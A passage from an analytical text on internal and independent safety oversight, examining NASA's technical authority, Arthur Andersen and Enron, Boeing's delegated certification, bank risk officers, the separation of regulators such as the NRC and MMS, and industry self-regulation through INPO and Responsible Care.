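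The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority that would set all technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle programme's safety staff.

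Two US Navy programmes served as models. In SUBSAFE, which certifies submarines against flooding, programme managers cannot relax a requirement without approval from the separate organisations that own the requirements and verify compliance. The director of Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, serves for at least eight years, and the programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Both are internal in the sense that the government checks its own vessels, so internal oversight can evidently coexist with an excellent record. But the investigators chose these programmes because they had succeeded, and did not look for failed programmes with the same structure.

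NASA created an independent technical authority. Its chief engineer gave named experts, called warrant holders, the power to set requirements and to approve or refuse exceptions. A headquarters fund paid for this work, and the experts did not report to programme managers. They had the same authority as the managers on questions of human safety, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters.

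The arrangement lasted about a year. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the field centres' existing engineering departments. The technical reporting line stayed separate from the programme managers' line until both reached the administrator. Engineers who worked on the projects themselves now exercised some of the authority. They knew the hardware better than a distant expert would, as premise R1 supposes, but they were also closer to the work they had to judge.

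The shuttle's later record is too short to show whether the reform helped. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before retiring in 2011, all of which returned safely. Before those missions, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

NASA's separate technical chain of command did not stop Boeing's troubled Starliner spacecraft from carrying two astronauts on its 2024 crewed test. In February 2026, NASA placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. When NASA released the findings, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that although Boeing had built Starliner, NASA had accepted it and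 launched the astronauts.

### Arthur Andersen's Professional Standards Group

At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, internal overseers saw the problem early. The firm's Professional Standards Group consisted of accounting experts who advised its auditors on difficult questions. According to press reports after the collapse, the partners who served the client could overrule these experts, which partners at the other large firms could not do.

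One member of the group, Carl Bass, objected from late 1999 to the accounting for some of Enron's deals with partnerships run by its own finance chief. The partners in Houston who handled the Enron audit went ahead anyway. In early 2001 they also let Enron combine the results of several financial vehicles, known as the Raptors, so that gains in some hid losses in others. According to the Supreme Court's 2005 opinion in the Andersen case, the firm's own experts considered this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules.

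Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000. When Andersen's senior partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year. The following month, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen took him off Enron matters. Bass later discovered that memos in the firm's files recorded him as agreeing with accounting he had opposed.

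The group had the expertise that premise R1 predicts, but it made no difference because the group had no veto and Bass had no protection from removal. Pressure also came from outside the firm, but barring Andersen's managers from reassigning Bass would have removed Enron's means of getting rid of him. A reporting line that bypassed the Houston partners might not have been enough, because the partners at the top of the firm also shared in the Enron fees.

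### Boeing's delegated certification

Some of Boeing's engineers have legal authority that Andersen's experts lacked. They check aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has too few engineers to do all the work itself. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and they reported to it. Under Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorises the company, and a unit inside the company selects and manages the engineers.

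Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In a September 2020 report, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the regulator.

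The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. This suggests that legal authority alone had not made the engineers feel secure, although a survey cannot show how often the pressure changed a decision. The committee found weaknesses at the FAA too, where managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

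Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the engineers whom companies select for this work and to assign its own specialists to advise them. It also prohibits companies from interfering with the engineers. These changes tied the engineers more closely to the regulator and gave them some protection from their managers, but Boeing still paid them.

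The Act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate through engineers' salaries and their ranking for furloughs. Protection against dismissal alone would not prevent either. In the model of the overseer's choice, an engineer whose manager can withhold a tenth of their salary each year still risks losing money by being honest, even if the chance of dismissal is zero.

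The pressure continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that it did not comply with the standards. In this case the internal check had at least identified the problem, and the regulator could penalise the interference.

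The FAA has nevertheless kept the system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. Since late September 2025 it has also let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken this task away from Boeing in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. It returned part of the work so that its inspectors could spend more time watching production, where they might catch defects earlier. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors if Boeing's engineers can refuse a certificate without being penalised for it.

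### Evidence from bank risk officers

Accident investigations and corporate scandals are a biased sample, because there is rarely an inquiry when a safety officer stops a bad decision. Banks allow a fairer comparison because many have a chief risk officer, who monitors risk across the whole bank, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested them all at about the same time.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of risk management at 72 listed American bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. Together, these companies held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the six items in their index concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The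 other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome is tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk when they compared different banks, and a 13.2% reduction when they compared each bank with itself in other years. Even a 13.2% reduction would lower the average loss on those worst days only from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

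The index cannot show which power accounts for the result. It measures status, pay and attention from the board, and has no item for a veto or for removal protection. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced it with separate measures of the risk officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, neither was significantly related to tail risk in comparisons of each bank with itself over time.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) focus on the reporting line in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 American banks as of 2006 and measured shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 38% of its value. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns.

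Detailed information on reporting lines was available for only 85 of the larger banks. Among these, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. These differences are very large, but only seven banks had an officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points for the effect of reporting to the board, and one or two unusual banks could change the estimate substantially.

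A bank with a risk committee that never met had returns about 31 points lower than a bank with no such committee, and each meeting in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet seven times a year for the bank's returns to exceed those of a bank without one, but the average committee met about four times. A committee that seldom meets might be the ceremonial kind of oversight that Meyer and Rowan described. It seems unlikely that the meetings themselves raised returns that much, since banks that took risk seriously probably held more of them.

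### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

The same doubt applies to the risk officers. A cautious bank may lend carefully and also pay its risk officer well, in which case the officer might contribute little to its safety. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model explanation, and some of their evidence supports it. Banks that suffered high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the years that followed and did no more than the others to strengthen it, which suggests that their attitude to risk was largely fixed.

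Selection can also work in the opposite direction and make risk officers look less effective than they are. A bank needs a strong risk officer more if it plans to take large risks, and the banks with high index scores did have less capital and larger derivatives trading operations.

Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for any part of its culture that stays constant, but not for a bank becoming more cautious and promoting its risk officer at the same time. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. This assumes that a bank's peers influence its risk management but not its later risk-taking. The association with lower tail risk remained. The method is open to question because a 1999 law that freed banks to enter new businesses may have contributed to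 the changes in those years. If the law affected large and small banks differently, it could have changed their later risks directly. Ellul and Yerramilli think selection and a real effect both matter and are very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues found no valid way to predict reporting lines independently of a bank's other characteristics, so their result is even more exposed to this problem.

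The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a more direct test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, compares how risk changed at banks that had to create these roles and at banks that already had them. It also compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. Neither comparison produced evidence that the new committees and officers reduced risk.

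CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary by the same four researchers, reports results from 120 versions of the analysis, using data from 2005 to 2018 and five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest. Chance alone might produce that many reductions. The evidence is weaker for risk officers than for committees because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison.

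This is strong evidence against the idea that an organisation becomes safer simply by appointing an overseer. It contradicts Ellul and Yerramilli less directly than it might seem to, because their index mostly measures how important the officer is, and a law can create a post without making its holder important. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer of some kind. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but did not give the officer a veto over the bank's business. A bank that resented the requirement could comply by appointing someone with little influence.

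A reporting line to the board also helps only if the board wants to hear bad news. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and significantly worse in some comparisons. They suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which before 2007 meant taking more risk. A risk officer who bypassed the chief executive and went to such a board could have found that the directors wanted more risk too.

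## Separating the regulator from the promoter

A government regulator can be in the same position as a risk officer with a risk-hungry board when its agency also promotes the industry or collects money from it. The usual remedy is to move the regulator into an agency of its own, and the argument for doing so has three premises:

- P1. The two jobs conflict, because strict regulation gets in the way of promotion or revenue.
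- P2. The job with more money and political backing wins.
- P3. Separation frees the regulator to do its own job properly.

P1 is often true. If an inspector shuts down an oil well, the government collects no royalties from it. P2 is less certain, because an agency could instead neglect promotion to regulate well. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) points out that research on agencies with conflicting goals suggests they tend to neglect one, but gives little indication of which. P3 assumes that the pressure on the regulator came from the agency's other job, and not from politicians or companies that can still pressure the regulator after the split.

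### The Atomic Energy Commission and Three Mile Island

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly complained that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a serious accident. Congress split the commission under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a research and development agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

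In March 1979, about four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did very little harm to public health, but President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to investigate. Most people call this commission the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny.

The Kemeny Commission reported in its overview, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that the "old promotional philosophy" of the Atomic Energy Commission still influenced the NRC's practices and some of its key officers. The NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that were already licensed. If its staff labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, a plant could receive a licence before the problem was solved. The damaged reactor had received its operating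 licence 13 months before the accident, with several safety issues still open.

Inspection was also weak. Inspectors often failed to make their own checks, and the NRC relied heavily on the industry's records. The NRC had only limited power to impose fines and rarely used it.

Some of these faults had little to do with promotion. The NRC paid more attention to equipment than to the people operating it, its offices communicated badly, and its five commissioners were unsure of their role. The Kemeny Commission also could not know how the old agency would have performed over the same four years. Even so, its findings are strong evidence against the idea that giving a regulator a new name and a single purpose changes its attitudes.

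The Kemeny Commission proposed keeping the split but replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who would bring in new staff. It also wanted a law making safety the agency's first priority. A separate committee of up to 15 people would report on the agency and the industry at least once a year. The plan gave up removal protection in exchange for clearer responsibility, since the president could have removed the administrator at any time.

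The NRC kept its five-member structure, although it did gain a separate enforcement office. Nuclear companies also founded a safety institute of their own.

Japan later followed a similar sequence. When the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in 2011, its safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Within months the government announced that it would move nuclear safety regulation to the environment ministry.

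### The Minerals Management Service

The US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased areas of seabed to oil and gas companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected the government's income from oil, gas and other minerals. By 2010 that income came to about $13 billion a year.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Department of the Interior announced in *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). One new bureau would handle leasing, another would enforce safety and environmental rules, and a separate office would collect revenue.

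Many commentators thought MMS had been too lenient because of its structure. Royalties depend on production, so an agency that collected them had a reason to regulate the companies leniently. Congress had also let MMS fund part of its budget from the money it collected from leases.

### Carrigan's evidence on mixed agencies

Carrigan first tested whether regulators with other functions generally perform worse. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored more than a thousand federal programmes, partly on whether they achieved their goals. Carrigan averaged each agency's scores on that measure and compared more than 140 agencies. Regulators with other functions scored about 9.5 points lower than agencies that did not combine regulation with other work, after adjusting for funding and for either political leaning or department. That gap is about a fifth of the typical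 score for a regulator with other functions.

This supports separation, but the details don't fit P2 well. The mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored about the same on average as the rest of their work (49.0 and 48.2). They should have scored lower if regulation was usually neglected in favour of the other function. Agencies that combined the functions seem to have performed worse at both.

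The scores are open to question because they came from a Republican White House and agencies with more conservative leanings scored noticeably higher, although Carrigan adjusted for this. They also measured whether programmes met their goals, which is not the same as preventing accidents. Functions were not assigned to agencies at random, so the mixed regulators may simply have had harder work.

### What happened inside MMS

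Carrigan's study of MMS challenges the case for separation more directly. The agency handled both revenue collection and regulation, but the two operations were already geographically far apart. The revenue division was based near Denver, while most of the offshore staff worked in Louisiana or elsewhere along the Gulf. In September 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 69% were in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado.

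The two divisions did not even share information well, and if anything the regulators were making it harder to collect revenue. When a company corrected the amount of oil it had reported, the offshore staff did not tell the revenue division, which might not discover the difference for years.

The worst misconduct was also in the revenue division. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported on a programme that took royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine employees had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from companies, and two admitted to sexual relationships with industry contacts. Three senior officials in the division had arranged post-retirement consulting contracts for two of the three.

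The regulatory side also had problems. A 2010 report found that staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, which oversaw drilling in part of the Gulf, had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sporting events, mostly before 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described, and moving the revenue staff to another agency would not have prevented it.

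Carrigan also doubts that the budget arrangement encouraged leniency. The money came from rent on leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving more drilling would eventually have reduced it, and Congress fixed in advance how much MMS could keep. The funding may even have helped oversight. The regulatory programme's budget fell by 24% in real terms in the years to 1997, then grew by 28% over the next twelve, after Congress let MMS use the rent for its core offshore work.

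Congress was unhappy with the revenue division's performance and repeatedly gave it more money, while the offshore division's budget shrank until the late 1990s. This gives P2 some support, since the two jobs were competing for funds and one was winning. But Congress made those budget decisions, and it would also set the budgets of two separate agencies.

### The pressure to produce

Leasing and safety regulation, by contrast, both belonged to the offshore division, whose staff worked closely together. Carrigan accepts that the goals of leasing and safety regulation could conflict, but argues that production came first because Congress, presidents and the public wanted it to.

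In 1995 Congress reduced royalties to encourage drilling in deep water. In 2006 it ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres in the Gulf for leasing within a year, including 5.8 million that had been off limits. In the agency's first 13 years, its staff appeared at 21 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. In the next 15 years they appeared at one. Between 1996 and 2009 the budgets for leasing and for assessing oil and gas resources grew by 3.7% a year, compared with 2.3% for regulation.

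Public opinion also shifted towards economic growth. In 1991, Americans who told Gallup they would put the environment before growth outnumbered those who preferred growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, slightly more people chose growth. Shortly before the spill, President Barack Obama said that modern oil rigs generally did not cause spills.

Carrigan therefore doubts that a regulator with no other job would have acted very differently. This is a judgement about something that never happened, and Carrigan allows that separation could have helped if it had protected officials from the pressure. A separate safety agency could at least have objected to the pace of leasing without contradicting its own plans. Some of the combined agency's scientists complained that managers had played down their findings about environmental risks. Managers would have had less reason to do so in an agency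 with no lease sales to complete.

### The cost of coordination

Separation also causes problems, and MMS was set up to solve them. Before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management leased the seabed, while the US Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected the royalties. The two agencies duplicated some tasks, neglected others and fought over who was responsible. Companies took oil from federal land without reporting it. An independent commission estimated that the Geological Survey's failures were costing the government several hundred million dollars a year.

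The Geological Survey is also a counterexample to P2. It was a scientific organisation, and it neglected the job that brought in the money. Its staff's training and interests seem to have mattered more than revenue.

Carrigan set out the trade-off in a formal model in which a politician assigns two functions to one agency or to two. A single agency can move staff between the functions as circumstances change. Its weakness is that it may misjudge how much the politician cares about each, and neglect the wrong one. The balance depends on how outside events affect the two goals:

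- If events usually help or harm both goals together, a wrong guess costs little, but the freedom to move staff is worth less too.
- If events affect the goals independently, both the benefit of flexibility and the risk of a wrong guess are large.
- If events that help one goal usually harm the other, separate agencies are typically better.

A politician who badly wants both goals to succeed has more reason to combine them. In the model, though, the best structure is the one that best suits the politician's preferences, and if the politician cares little about safety, that structure may neglect it.

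In the 2010 break-up, some functions were harder to separate than others. Interior moved the revenue staff into their new office by October 2010 with little difficulty, because they already worked separately. Splitting leasing from safety took another year, and Interior warned that the two new bureaus would still have to work closely together.

In July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged its leasing bureau, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), with its safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, lists duplicated leadership, administration and computer systems among the reasons. Erik Milito, president of the offshore industry's trade association, had made a similar case in April. He said in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that two overlapping agencies administering the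 same law could cause inconsistency and delay.

Interior also argued that the root causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster were mainly failures by companies, not how MMS was organised. This is a weak reason for the merger, because catching such failures is a safety regulator's job. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* notes that a national commission's findings support the view that the agency's regulatory shortcomings contributed to the disaster.

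The order leaves revenue collection separate, to avoid conflicts of interest. Carrigan's evidence suggests that Interior has kept apart the two functions that interfered with each other least and rejoined the two most likely to conflict. Leasing and safety are also the functions that most need to share information, so the saving may be real. But the merger comes when pressure to lease is strong. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, reports that a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who investigated offshore drilling regulation after the spill have warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

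Governments can protect a regulator without creating a new agency. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the Federal Reserve keep both monetary policy and bank supervision, partly because contact with banks gave it useful information. Congress also created a vice chair for supervision to give that work more weight. Government Executive's *Are Mixed Missions Always Evil?* describes how Congress strengthened an internal advocate for taxpayers at the American tax authority instead of splitting enforcement from customer service. Such arrangements keep the information in one place, but like any other internal reform, they need real authority.

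### What the new agency takes with it

Separation can fix the conflict that arises when one manager is responsible for both regulation and promotion. The official who decides whether to stop a well no longer has to meet a target for leasing the seabed. After 2010, though, the leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary at Interior, so the conflict moved up to that official instead of ending.

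The new agency also tends to inherit the old one's staff, as the Kemeny Commission found. They are hard to replace when the industry is the main source of expertise. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who led MMS at the time of the spill, testified that schools did not teach people how rigs worked, and compared the job to a car mechanic's, which requires time under the bonnet. A new offshore regulator therefore has to recruit inspectors from much the same places as the old one.

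Elected politicians also keep their influence over a separate regulator. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) distinguishes formal independence from independence in practice, which also depends on factors such as funding and the political situation. The NRC has been separate from the promotion of nuclear power for half a century, yet in June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, the first such dismissal in its history. Hanson had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that at a meeting that summer, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, which now promotes nuclear power, told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it to.

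A presidential order of May 2025 also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a licence for a new reactor. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that the order enforces its deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover. The NRC lost 510 employees and hired 59 in 16 months, according to figures from one of its commissioners in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%.

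The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the charge that the agency has given up its independence. In *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026), Nieh argues that rising demand for electricity requires regulators to license reactors faster, and he promised senators at a budget hearing that there would be no rubber-stamping. Faster licensing need not be less safe, since some of the old delay may have served no purpose. But in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Nieh was asked whether the NRC has properly assessed the combined effect of its changes to 47 regulations on safety and independent oversight. Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the regulator in 1974, but the president who appoints its commissioners can still want more reactors.

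## Oversight bodies founded by the industry itself

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants, in addition to the NRC's oversight. The American chemical industry made a similar attempt ten years later. Its programme, Responsible Care, followed a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people.

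An oversight body founded by the industry is outside each company but belongs to all of them jointly. The companies have a reason to make it strict if the public blames the whole industry for one member's accident. But each company would also like the others to do the work, which economists call free riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also describes adverse selection, in which poor performers join to benefit from the group's good name, and moral hazard, in which members make less effort once they have joined.

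### How INPO inspects and grades plants

INPO is hardly independent of the industry. Its members pay dues based on how many plants and reactors they have, and they elect its board, which consisted of 14 utility executives when INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) appeared. But a utility with a bad inspection result cannot dismiss INPO without persuading the other utilities, which could suffer from an accident at its plant. In the model of the overseer's choice, *q* is therefore low for a finding about one plant. It would be higher for a finding that threatened every utility's profits, because the whole board would have a reason to resist, as the audit firms resisted the Public Oversight Board.

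The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in 2011. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. They spend two weeks on plant data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on the report. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it avoids the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

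The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at that meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew how his nuclear reactors were doing, but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

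The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage to the plants, decontamination and interruptions to power. It sees INPO's ratings and charges well-rated sites less. It also requires members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no utility has tried the second option.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO normally tells the utility about a problem and lets the utility report it, but it must make sure the NRC learns of any legally reportable defect.

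### Peach Bottom

INPO owes much of its reputation to its handling of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to the National Commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987, and INPO's harsh criticism then contributed to several top executives losing their jobs.

A confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to the company's board on 11 January 1988 complicates this account. At INPO's request, the company forwarded the letter to the NRC with a covering note by one of its senior executives (Austin, 1988). The letter later became public under freedom of information law.

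According to Pate, INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. The National Commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, INPO sent a team to check on progress, and in late 1986 it raised the grade to 4.

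The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987 because General Electric engineers had reported that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they had first told its managers, without success. INPO had repeatedly criticised the supervision of the operators but apparently did not know how bad things were. The NRC had also missed a chance to act. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, records that an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985 and that no violation was charged.

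INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It set up an industry panel, which told the company's leaders that they were refusing to accept responsibility. In August 1987 Pate warned a board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last, and in September INPO rated the plant 5 again. INPO still had difficulty getting information. In December the company refused to show it the internal investigation records, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. In one of the investigation's interviews, a witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

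In a letter, Pate blamed the company's senior management and asked that the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC receive copies. Austin accepted in a covering note that management was responsible, but said the letter raised no new substantive issues.

In the letter, Pate also criticised Philadelphia Electric's plans for internal reform. The company proposed quality monitors on every shift, a new management assistance staff, a larger role for its review board and further groups to supervise these overseers. Pate thought some of these were necessary but that together they were excessive, because they would weaken the accountability of the managers who ran the plant. The company's proposals are much like what Bromley and Powell predict, that an organisation which fails to reach its goals will keep adding structure. Pate's criticism conflicts with the Columbia investigators' advice to move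 safety decisions away from line managers, although he objected more to the number of overseers than to having any.

INPO's inspections, grades and private warnings did not fix Peach Bottom for more than two years, even though the insurer could also see the evaluations. The company replaced its leaders after the NRC had closed the plant. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a detailed study of INPO, later called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom may still make private pressure look weaker than it usually is, because other plants with poor grades may have improved without outsiders knowing.

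### Secrecy and the safety record

Utilities let INPO evaluate their plants on the understanding that the results stay private. They are not allowed to share its reports with outsiders, and when INPO shares a lesson with the industry, it removes the plant's name. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site, but the public never sees them, so people who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not look up its grade.

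INPO therefore has good access but no right to publish its findings, and it relies on other utilities, the insurer and the NRC to act on them. Outsiders cannot check whether its grades are fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that some inspections lacked rigour and has asked whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality.

The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses to workers had fallen by a factor of seven. INPO published these figures itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than to the NRC or better equipment. A reliable plant also earns more money, so many of INPO's demands probably paid for themselves.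 It is harder to know how effective INPO would be at promoting a safety measure that only costs money. Its inspections also did not prevent the serious deterioration of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, on which INPO issued a report in 2002.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also needed to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in October 1989.

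The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. The association could expel members, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a company for falling short.

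King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It matched employment data with the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which manufacturers report their emissions of toxic chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

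They measured performance in three steps:

- They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.
- For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this prediction, so a positive score meant a dirty plant.
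- They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from one year to the next.

Their main regression was

*Improvement* = *β*′*x* + *δR* + *ε*

where *R* is 1 for members and 0 for other companies, *x* contains characteristics such as size and earlier emissions, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. If Responsible Care worked, *δ* should have been positive. It was negative and statistically significant, which means that members improved more slowly than similar non-members.

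Members had also polluted more in 1990 than non-members of similar size and line of business, which is consistent with adverse selection. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped poor performers hide, because outsiders could no longer easily tell them from the rest.

The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it brought no benefit. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members continued to improve at about their earlier pace after 1990, while non-members improved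 faster than before. The programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it.

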